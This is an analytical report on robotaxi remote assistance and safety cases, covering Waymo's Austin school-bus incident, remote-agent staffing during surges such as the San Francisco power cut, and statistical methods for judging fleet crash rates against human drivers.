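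When a Waymo car has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can nudge it, prompting it to creep forward a short distance at fixed steering angles. It is unclear from Waymo's letter whether the planning software checks this movement first. If the command goes straight to the controllers, the nudge is also remote driving. Because Waymo had used the tool only in training, a safety case would need test evidence for it.

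According to Aurora's letter, narrow powers improve security because an intruder cannot use remote steering or braking if the truck has no such function. But narrow powers can leave a car in the way. Around the start of March 2026, a Waymo robotaxi blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, and a police officer had to get in and drive it away, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* counts at least six similar incidents. Tesla says it allows direct control to avoid this kind of delay. Broader powers do not guarantee a quick rescue, though. Yoshida describes a driverless Tesla stuck in an Austin construction zone. The passenger had to call for help, and the car took about four minutes to get out.

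After a collision, moving the car quickly may be the wrong aim. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car hit a student, who reported minor injuries, and stopped in its lane. A remote agent called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, the NTSB reports. This sequence is close to what Koopman recommended after the Cruise crash. However, Waymo states in its letter that its ADS is designed to pull over after detecting a collision, with or without confirmation from a person. A safety case for this design would have to show that the software can detect when someone is trapped under the car.

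The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that two Chinese companies, Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide, give their remote staff more control by letting them drive the vehicles, which is called teleoperation. In its letter, Waymo also contrasts its approach with that of Chinese companies, though it competes with them.

In Germany, a 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act created the technical supervisor for level 4 vehicles, a role that Shi and colleagues classify as remote assistance. If a car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must be able to reach a minimal risk condition and inform the supervisor. The supervisor can then release a manoeuvre that the car offers or suggest another. The car must check the manoeuvre and may reject it if carrying it out would endanger someone. At the cones, the supervisor could release the car to cross the centre line, but the car could reject the manoeuvre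 because of an oncoming cyclist. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the supervisor has to investigate what triggered it and whether it was necessary before the car leaves the minimal risk condition. Since December 2025, Germany has also allowed remote driving, under an ordinance limited to five years.

### The school bus in Austin

The Waymo car that passed the school bus on 12 January 2026 approached from the opposite direction, on an undivided street with two through-lanes each way. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with active signals and stay stopped.

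The NTSB reports that after the Waymo car stopped, three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it. The ADS then sent a remote agent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. Another vehicle drove by in the lane to the Waymo car's right before the agent answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus, and a vehicle behind it followed.

The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the passing vehicles prompted the question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. If the traffic did make the software less certain, it may also have misled the agent, because drivers who ignore a bus make its signals look inactive.

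The mistake was probably not caused by a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence, the two factors Markey's office asked about. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's letter mentions agents with foreign licences only in the Philippines. The stop arms were still out when the car passed, so a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown them too. The wording of the question the agent answered may have contributed, because it combined two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. With separate questions, the software could have compared each answer with what the car's cameras showed.

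Five weeks after the incident, Waymo wrote to Markey that its ADS is designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions, and that it validates this in every software release. Markey had also asked about any crashes or near misses in which remote assistance played a role, but Waymo declined to answer, calling the information confidential. When the NTSB published its preliminary account in March, Waymo said it appreciated the agency's work (World Auto Forum's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). After a Waymo car passed another Austin school bus on 25 March, the company promised to keep working with the school district and the NTSB (Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*). Waymo did not explain in either statement why the ADS accepted the agent's answer. NHTSA opened a further inquiry in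 November, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

The other companies said little more about past incidents. Motional reported no crash or near miss that remote assistance had caused or contributed to. May Mobility called the information confidential, and Aurora repeated that its staff only give advice. Zoox pointed to its public crash reports, but these would not normally include an event like the one in Austin, which involved no crash.

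### When the software can reject advice

Waymo's assurance about unsafe paths is plausible. If an agent draws a path through the worker at the cones, the car's cameras and lidar detect the worker independently of the agent, so the trajectory check can reject the path.

In Austin, the agent did not suggest a path, and the NTSB did not report anything in the car's way. Driving on was wrong because the bus's signals meant the car had to stop, and the ADS's query was about those signals.

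Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, shows why such a mistake is hard to reject. Suppose the software's own estimate is a 30% chance that the signals are active. Agents wrongly answer "No" for 2% of buses with active signals, and correctly answer "No" for 99% of the others. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.30 × 0.02) / (0.30 × 0.02 + 0.70 × 0.99) ≈ 0.009

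or about 0.9%. Software that trusts this estimate may well drive on. If its own estimate had been 99%, the chance after the same "No" would still be 67%, and the car should stay where it is. The software can therefore reject a wrong answer when its own evidence is strong, but that is when it has least need to ask.

Companies could set a stricter limit, such as requiring the remaining chance to be below 0.1% before the car moves. In the 30% case, one "No" would not meet that limit, but a second "No" from an agent whose mistakes are independent of the first agent's would lower the chance to about 0.02%.

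In an earlier case, in January 2024, a Waymo car ran a red light after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command, and a moped rider with a green light fell, apparently while reacting to the car. Koopman writes in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that no one reported injuries. Axios describes an incident, possibly the same one, in which the light looked yellow in the operator's video but had already turned red. A car can guard against such outdated answers by discarding advice based on an old picture and checking the light again before it moves. These checks would not have helped in Austin, where the signals had not changed.

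A remote assistant's advice can weaken the software's check against bad advice. Shi and colleagues describe an assistant who marks an area as drivable although the software has detected an object there. The software may then ignore the object, which could make it less able to avoid a collision. They conclude that the assistant must monitor the car continuously in such cases. Waymo's assistants do not normally do this, so Waymo's software would have to keep treating the object as an obstacle whatever the assistant answered.

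In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, Koopman criticises the companies' letters for implying that remote operators have no responsibility for safety because the computer is in charge. The Austin incident supports this criticism because the agent's answer determined whether the manoeuvre happened, even though the ADS performed all of it.

### Counting wrong answers

Even a low error rate produces many wrong answers in a large fleet. Suppose agents answer 10,000 questions about whether a school bus has active signals, and 30% of the buses do. If agents miss 2% of those 3,000 buses, they wrongly clear 60 cars to pass. If they also wrongly report active signals on 1% of the other 7,000 buses, 70 cars wait for no reason.

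A company could ask a second agent whenever the first answers "No", and let the car go only if both answer "No". It could instead skip asking agents and keep the car stopped until the bus moves off or its signals clearly end.

| Policy | Cars wrongly cleared | Cars that wait for no reason | Human answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 60 | 70 | 10,000 |
| Second answer after a "No", independent errors | About 1 | About 139 | 16,990 |
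| Second answer after a "No", a quarter of misses shared | About 16 | About 139 | 16,990 |
| Stay stopped | 0 | 7,000 | 0 |

The second answer is much less useful if both agents make mistakes for the same reason. Glare on the camera or a badly worded question could mislead both. If such causes account for a quarter of the 60 wrong clearances, the second agent would miss those 15 however careful they were, and about one more by chance. A different camera view or a differently worded question would help more than a second person looking at the same screen. The second agent should also not see the first one's answer.

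If each extra answer takes ten seconds, the second agents add about 19 hours of waiting across the 10,000 questions. The rule to stay stopped adds about 78 hours if the 7,000 cars without active signals in front of them wait an average of 40 seconds, and some of those cars block other traffic. The rule also fails if the software does not recognise the bus or misreads the signals as off. Cars that follow the rule still need a way to leave when they face an empty bus parked for the afternoon.

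A compromise is to keep the car stopped for two minutes before an agent may release it. If only 1% of stops with active signals lasted that long, agents would get questions about 30 buses instead of 3,000, and a 2% miss rate would produce less than one wrong clearance. But the longest stops are likely to include those where a child in a wheelchair is boarding, which agents may find harder to judge than the average stop.

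The 2% is an assumption. A company would have to measure the real rate for each type of question and keep measuring it, because the questions change as the software improves. Motional reports that unusual static obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% by early 2026, after its cars got better at driving around them. A low error rate on questions about parked vans would be poor evidence of how well agents answer questions about school buses.

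## Sizing the remote team: delay, workload and surges

A correct answer from a remote agent helps little if the car has already blocked a junction for twenty minutes. The car's wait depends on network delay, time in the queue, and how long the agent takes to study the scene and reply.

Suppose an agent needs 10 seconds to look at the video and answer, and each message takes 0.15 seconds to travel. If an agent is free, the car gets its answer after 10.3 seconds. A slower connection, at 0.25 seconds each way, raises that to 10.5 seconds. If the request first waits ten minutes in a queue, this 0.2-second difference hardly matters.

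### Network delay

Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected figures from the other companies.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | Not published |
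| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to agent, 80 ms back | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not published | Not published |

The companies may not all measure the same thing, and a median does not reveal how slow the slowest messages are.

Remote driving involves a delay in each direction, because video has to reach the driver and commands have to return to the car. If each delay is 150 milliseconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 4.2 metres between recording a hazard and receiving the command, even if the driver reacts instantly. At 250 milliseconds each way, it travels 6.9 metres. Delay also makes steering harder, because the error has changed by the time the driver's correction reaches the car. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

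Delay matters less for remote advice than for remote driving. Cones that close a lane are still there half a second later, and the ADS keeps braking for cyclists while it waits for advice. Advice about a traffic light is an exception because the light can change, unless the car checks it again before moving. Markey's office points out that nobody has established how much delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

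The office also argues that the companies have conceded the importance of delay, because their cars often pull over when the connection is poor. But if a car can pull over without help, a slow connection delays the trip but does not make it less safe. The argument is stronger when a car cannot get out of the way by itself and has to wait in the middle of a junction for the remote team to answer.

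### How many agents a fleet needs

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 cars. That is the latest public count of agents, although the fleet had grown to about 4,000 by October. Whether 70 is enough depends on how often the cars request help. Senator Ed Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, for that figure, and all of them refused to give it.

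The calculation itself is simple:

busy agents = requests per hour × hours per request

Suppose each of 3,000 cars sends one request an hour and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. On average, 25 agents are then busy. If the cars make their requests independently, that number typically varies by about five (the square root of 25), so a team of 70 is more than enough.

| Situation | Requests per hour | Time per request | Agents needed | Result with 70 agents |
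|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hour | 3,000 | 30 seconds | 25 | Almost no waiting |
| Four times the requests | 12,000 | 30 seconds | 100 | Backlog grows by 3,600 an hour |
| Four times the requests, harder questions | 12,000 | 60 seconds | 200 | Backlog grows by 7,800 an hour |

In the second case, 70 agents can answer 8,400 requests an hour, so the backlog at first grows by one request every second. Growth slows because a waiting car sends no new requests. The backlog levels off once about 900 cars are waiting or getting help, since the other 2,100 then send only as many requests as the agents can handle. Nearly a third of the fleet is then stuck at any moment, and the average request takes more than six minutes.

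The ratio of agents to cars is the same in all three cases. It is a rough guide only while the cars need help for unrelated reasons, and a power cut or an earthquake makes hundreds of them need help at once. Also, when seventy agents are on duty, far fewer may be able to take a particular request. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, agents may answer only the types of request they are certified for, and a US-based Event Response Team handles collisions and calls from police.

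The assumed rate of one request an hour could be very wrong. The closest public figure is Hubbard's count for California, where Waymo cars stopped for remote help about once every 200 miles in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo's fleet was driving about four million miles a week in February. At the Californian rate, it would make about 120 stops an hour, only enough to keep one agent busy if each stop took 30 seconds to handle. But this count leaves out requests from cars that keep moving and routine jobs such as checking whether a cabin is clean.

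Waymo expects its cars to need less help per mile as the software improves. Stumpf (2026) reports in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. If each of 20,000 cars sent a request only every six or seven hours, 25 busy agents would again be enough in an ordinary hour. A company that cut its team to match would be less able to handle a city-wide event, when all the cars in a much larger fleet might need help at once.

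### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent before proceeding, and wait at the junction until the agent responds.

Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi rides. The city gave its own account in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the fire, police and emergency departments. Together they give this sequence:

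| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Some traffic lights are out, and Waymo's cars cross the junctions without notable problems |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arrive at the substation and have to move a Waymo car to let other crews in |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to their depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
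| 5:14 p.m. | The city dispatches an ambulance, which a disabled Waymo car then delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 p.m. | The city sends crews to another fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of them |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher calling Waymo about that car is still on hold |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |

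Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area for at least part of the time. By the commission's definition, they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without outside help. This figure counts stops, and many cars must have stopped more than once, although the county transportation authority, SFCTA, describes it as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in at least 63 others people had to retrieve it. Waymo adds that some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge.

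The emergency hotline failed along with the queue for remote assistance. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. They were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand, but the city documented at least four such incidents and considers that an undercount. Stalled cars also blocked public transport in seven reported incidents, once delaying a vehicle for 41 minutes.

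Waymo's published totals do not fully explain the overload. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every crossing had needed a 30-second answer, five or six agents could have done the work, about 58 agent-hours, over the eleven hours. The requests must have been bunched together, taken much longer than 30 seconds to answer, come repeatedly from the same cars or gone to a small group of qualified agents. Waymo has not released the data that would settle this. It initially treated even the number of stops as confidential, and at a city hearing in March it declined to disclose the ratio of agents to cars or how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

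Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". The timeline supports this view. The lights had been failing for hours before the requests surged, and Waymo took another 55 minutes to suspend the service. By then, suspending service could prevent new trips but not clear the cars already stuck. Some were blocking each other, as Smith observed, so agents who handled each request separately could resolve one car's request while another car still blocked it.

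Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a safety precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they worked during smaller power cuts. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a blackout area so that cars there request fewer confirmations. The company also told the hearing that it had trained its hotline staff further and begun to prioritise urgent problems. Requesting fewer confirmations shortens the queue but also removes some human checks, so Waymo needs evidence that its cars cross dark junctions safely without them.

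A company can also withdraw cars before the queue forms. Zoox monitors how busy its agents are and, if necessary, reduces the number of available robotaxis, brings in more agents or transfers requests to another centre. In the fourfold surge above, a company with 70 agents would have to park about 900 of its 3,000 cars to keep up. If it does nothing, about the same number will be stuck in traffic lanes and junctions, waiting for an agent. The company has to act early, because cars may need help while they look for somewhere to park.

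San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of each fleet, and joint exercises to test them. Waymo told the commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's rulemaking should address. The city has the better argument, since Waymo's fixes mainly deal with dark traffic lights. An earthquake could also damage roads and mobile networks, and Koopman says in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

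### The blocked ambulance in Austin

A car can also get stuck at a critical moment when there is no known backlog. Early one Sunday morning around the start of March 2026, a Waymo car was picking up a passenger near the scene of a mass shooting in Austin. It tried to turn around and stopped sideways across the road in front of an ambulance.

Axios reconstructed the response from a bystander's video. A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the recording and scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo's specialists. About 30 seconds later, the officer was able to get into the driver's seat. Switching off the automated system and driving the car to a nearby garage took almost another minute. Waymo said the whole episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance found another route, and police reported no serious consequences.

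More agents might not have helped, because Waymo's remote staff could not drive the car away. The officer followed Waymo's training guide, so the procedure worked as intended, but it took the officer away from a mass shooting. At a hearing in San Francisco soon afterward, Waymo and city officials agreed that companies rely too much on emergency crews to move disabled cars.

California has since passed SB 1246, which allows fines of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to International Business Times UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The 40-minute ambulance delay in San Francisco might have exceeded that limit, but the Austin blockage would have been well under it. From 2028 the law also imposes stronger requirements for local support staff.

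According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill required one remote assistant or driver for every five passenger vehicles. Under that rule, Waymo would have needed 600 people on duty for its 3,000 cars instead of 70. That would cover every case in the queue example, but 575 of them would be idle in an ordinary hour. A CalMatters summary of the bill instead describes a requirement for enough communications capacity to handle the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. This peak-load requirement fits the San Francisco problem better than a fixed ratio, provided the company also has enough agents to answer.

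### Training, shifts and fatigue

The companies' letters to Markey describe how they prepare their agents and how long the agents work.

| Company | Training | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Courses, shadowing, supervised practice and skill assessments | 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week |
| May Mobility | Boot camp and simulation, then supervised work with real vehicles | 7¾ hours, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked |
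| Motional | About 60 days of classroom, closed-course and supervised training | Not stated |
| Tesla | Classroom and driving practice, then simulated cases | About 7.5 hours of active work, at most five days in a row |
| Waymo | A test for each type of request, and retraining every six months | Typically nine-hour shifts |

Aurora's shifts are the longest, but Interiano describes fatigue training, a way to report tiredness without being punished, and breaks taken away from the desk. None of the letters includes error rates by hour of the shift, which a safety case would need to justify either a 12-hour shift or a shorter one.

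Waymo keeps tasks short and lets tired agents log out, and the system then reassigns their work. This is a sensible way to limit fatigue on a normal day, but in a surge every agent who takes a break lengthens the queue. Waymo also judges agents on correctness and handling time, and these goals conflict when hundreds of cars are waiting.

A Waymo agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and has to retrain. That makes sense if the agent was careless, but retraining does not fix a badly worded question or a blurred picture. Aurora investigates what caused each error and may change its software or procedures as a result.

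### The dispute over staff abroad

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. None of the other six companies uses remote assistants abroad, and Markey's office calls the practice risky because of longer delays, weaker legal control over data and cybersecurity, and agents who have never passed a US driving test. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that the Republican congressman Buddy Carter shares the concern.

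Waymo replies that delay depends more on network distance than on geographic distance. Its two US sites are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay. Its Philippine agents need a local driving licence, a clean record and good English, and they learn the traffic rules of the places they serve. They do not handle the most complex emergencies. With four sites, agents elsewhere can take over if one centre fails.

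Delay is the weakest argument against using overseas staff. An extra 100 milliseconds each way adds a fifth of a second to an exchange that takes several seconds. Licensing is a more serious concern because agents answer questions about traffic law, but a US licence does not guarantee a correct answer. An agent in Michigan wrongly cleared a car to pass a school bus in Austin. Waymo would have to publish each site's error rates for the same types of question to settle the matter.

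Concerns about legal control are harder to dismiss. In *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, Miller (2026) defends remote assistance as a normal support service, like a taxi driver radioing a dispatcher, but thinks that work across borders makes accountability and oversight more difficult. A US investigator can visit a control room in Arizona far more easily than one in the Philippines.

The early version of SB 1246 would have required both remote assistants and remote drivers to work in the United States and hold a Californian licence. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the two jobs are too different for the same rules and called the licence requirement arbitrary. In CalMatters' summary of the later version, the location and licence rules apply to remote drivers. Waymo's agents in the Philippines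 could therefore keep giving advice, unless the state accepted Koopman's argument that such advice can amount to driving.

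## Setting the safety target and measuring it on the road

A company's cars will sometimes crash no matter how well it trains its remote staff, so the company has to state how much risk it will accept. This statement is called an acceptance criterion. The same fleet can meet one reasonable criterion and fail another.

### Four kinds of acceptance criterion

The simplest criterion is that the cars crash less often per mile than average human drivers on the same roads. Police records make this fairly easy to check. But the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone.

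A stricter criterion is to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses this standard for its safety principles. Nobody records how many miles careful drivers cover, so a company has to compare its system with a model of such a driver, or with expert judgement of particular situations.

The California DMV's draft definition of a safety case has absence of unreasonable risk as its top claim. Whether a risk is unreasonable is a matter of judgement rather than a number. ISO 26262, the standard on electrical and electronic malfunctions, defines a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context by society's moral standards. Even a small risk can be unreasonable if the company knows of a cheap fix and doesn't apply it. Waymo also uses absence of unreasonable risk as the top-level goal of its safety case, and makes it testable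 by dividing up the possible hazards and setting acceptance criteria for them.

A company or regulator can set limits for a particular hazard or group. For example, it could require that autonomous vehicles injure no more pedestrians per mile than human drivers do.

The invented figures below show injury crashes per 100 million miles for a fleet that halves the total.

| Type of injury crash | Average drivers | Careful drivers | Fleet |
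|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles | 340 | 125 | 120 |
| With pedestrians or cyclists | 45 | 18 | 60 |
| In work zones | 15 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 400 | 150 | 200 |

The fleet has far fewer crashes than average drivers would, but 50 more than careful drivers would. It also fails the limit set for pedestrians and cyclists, who are worse off than they would be with average drivers. If the work-zone crashes come from a known fault, and the company could avoid them by routing its cars around closed lanes, they are an unreasonable risk regardless of the fleet's total number of crashes.

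In a single average, improvements for one group can offset harm to another. This fleet benefits people in cars but increases the risk to pedestrians, who never chose to use it. A safety case therefore needs several criteria, each of which becomes a claim the company must support.

### How many miles a claim needs

Suppose a fleet has driven m miles without a death. If its true rate were r deaths per mile, and deaths occurred independently, the chance of seeing none would be e^(−rm). To be 95% confident that the fleet is better than r, the company needs this chance to be 5% or less:

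m = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND published the best-known version of this calculation in 2016. At the US rate of the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, it gives 275 million miles. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports that the latest federal estimate, for the first half of 2026, is 1.02. At that rate the fleet needs 294 million miles, because it takes more driving to show that the fleet matches a lower death rate. The National Safety Council, a non-profit organisation, puts the rate for the same half-year at 1.12 in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*. That rate reduces the requirement to 267 million miles.

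Each death raises the number of miles a fleet needs to support the same claim. At a rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet needs 465 million miles after one death and 617 million after two. A death counts even if another driver caused the crash, because the human rate also includes deaths regardless of fault.

The national rate is also a poor match for a city taxi service. It covers rural highways, and it counts people killed, whereas fleet studies usually count vehicles involved in crashes. Comparing crashed vehicles with crashes can make a fleet look twice as dangerous as it is. If two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles matches these drivers, but seems twice as bad when compared with one crash per 200 miles.

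The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, provides a better-matched figure. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in Waymo's cities, excluding freeways. That is about 2.2 drivers per 100 million miles, which lowers the requirement to 136 million miles.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no such event |
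|---|---|---|
| Death, whole United States | 0.0102 | 294 million |
| Vehicle in a fatal crash, IIHS study areas | 0.022 | 136 million |
| Vehicle in a crash with serious injury or death, Waymo's benchmark | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Vehicle in a crash with any reported injury, Waymo's benchmark | 3.77 | 0.8 million |

A fleet can test its injury rate much sooner than its death rate because injuries are more common. At four million miles a week, Waymo's pace in early 2026, a fleet needs nearly a year and a half to drive the 294 million miles for deaths, but less than four weeks to drive the 14 million for injuries. A real fleet will have some injury crashes and so need more miles than the table shows, but still far fewer than for deaths. But a system could prevent many minor crashes and still have a rare fault that kills people.

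### Why new software weakens old miles

The calculation also assumes that the same system drove all the miles. Suppose a fleet has had three serious-injury crashes in 261 million miles. The company then installs faulty software that has these crashes at twice the human rate, and the fleet has four more in the next 10 million miles. The combined record is seven crashes where human drivers would have had about 57, so the calculation still shows an 88% reduction even though the current software is more dangerous than human drivers.

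Even if the new software had no serious crashes in those 10 million miles, its own record would be only weak evidence that it was safer than average drivers. They would have had about two such crashes over that distance, and a system no safer than them would have none 12% of the time.

Waymo combines the miles driven by all its versions. It argues that splitting them would leave too few for each version, and that researchers routinely combine different makers' products when they study features such as automatic emergency braking. Waymo relies on checks before release to show that each new version is safe. The combined record is useful evidence that those checks have worked so far, but it can't show that they worked for the latest version.

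### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below are calculated from the crash reductions it publishes. The intervals treat its crashes as independent events and don't include any error in the human benchmark.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
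|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. Front-to-rear crashes with injuries fell by only 48%, and they make up nearly half of the injury crashes that remain.

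In February 2026 the figure usually given for Waymo was 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than the benchmark over 127 million miles, counted through September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). The reduction later rose to 92% at 170 million miles and 94% at 220 million. With a constant benchmark of about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, each figure implies roughly three such crashes. The percentage has probably risen because Waymo drove further with few or no new serious crashes. Some crashes could still be missing from the count, because Waymo classes a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it, and marks it "unknown" until it has the report.

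The result for all injuries depends partly on a correction for unreported crashes. Human drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human benchmark to 3.77 per million miles. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so any unreported human crashes in those categories would make its cars compare less favorably.

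Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles to detect a difference in them. Its benchmark covers only surface streets, so the record provides no comparison for freeways, where the California DMV stopped Waymo's service in November.

Waymo's researchers developed the method in peer-reviewed papers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, but the journal did not review each later update. The 2024 paper covered 7.1 million miles and reported 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes (summarised in Jang 2026, *Where ADS Crashes Differ*). The 2025 paper covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo also publishes its crash list, mileage and benchmark data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

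### What insurers and outside researchers found

Teoh and colleagues at IIHS selected crashes themselves instead of relying on Waymo's selection. They took the reports that all operators must file with NHTSA, removed duplicates, and read the crash descriptions. For each crash, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. Of 736 crashes, 22% met this standard, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with no driver.

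These 64 crashes occurred in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. No Waymo car was in a fatal crash, but human drivers would have had only about one on average over that distance, and none a third of the time.

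The estimates for smaller groups are much less certain. In the IIHS data, Waymo cars were in three crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times the human one, but the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. That range is compatible with either a large benefit for cyclists or serious harm, so the IIHS data alone could not have supported a separate safety claim for cyclists, even though the overall result was clear. Waymo's newer figures, with nine cyclist injury crashes where it would expect 65, are stronger evidence of a benefit.

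In San Francisco, the size of Waymo's estimated safety benefit depends on the human benchmark. Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS put it at 1.27. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, whereas Teoh and colleagues used police records for the whole urban area. The rate for Waymo's cars also differs, at 0.67 in Waymo's data and 0.31 in the IIHS data, partly because the IIHS study excluded crashes too minor for a reasonable person to report. Despite the fivefold difference in benchmarks, both analyses found a lower injury crash rate for Waymo's cars than for human drivers, by 90% in Waymo's analysis and 76% in the IIHS study.

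The IIHS team found that autonomous vehicles' rate of police-reportable crashes of all kinds was only 35% lower than human drivers' in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure was based on just two crashes.

The reinsurer Swiss Re has compared insurance claims, which reflect who was liable as well as who was involved. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with human drivers of recent car models, which have better safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Swiss Re worked with Waymo on this comparison, so the IIHS study is more independent, although it also had to use Waymo's own mileage.

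### Objections to the comparison

Many Waymo cars have nobody inside, so fewer people can get hurt. In the IIHS data, 48% of the driverless Waymo cars in police-reportable crashes were empty. Across all operators, Jang found that people were injured in 66% of comparable human crashes but in only 28% of crashes involving driverless cars. The figure was 44% for occupied driverless cars, so Jang estimated that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. The rest could still have other causes, since occupied cars may drive at different times and on different streets.

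Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars. Its better reply is that crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82%, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Empty seats therefore can't explain that drop, though they probably exaggerate the drop in injuries.

Another objection is that Waymo's cars drive in easier conditions than human drivers do. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo runs only on city streets it has already mapped. Waymo's weighting by location accounts for part of this difference, but not for time of day. Human drivers crash more often late at night, and 41% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes. If Waymo drives more at night than human drivers do, the benchmark crash rate is too low and Waymo's result is better than it seems.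 *Do time of day and day of week matter* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) has since used new mileage data to build benchmarks for different hours and days. These adjustments can't show how the cars would perform in snow, because the five cities get hardly any.

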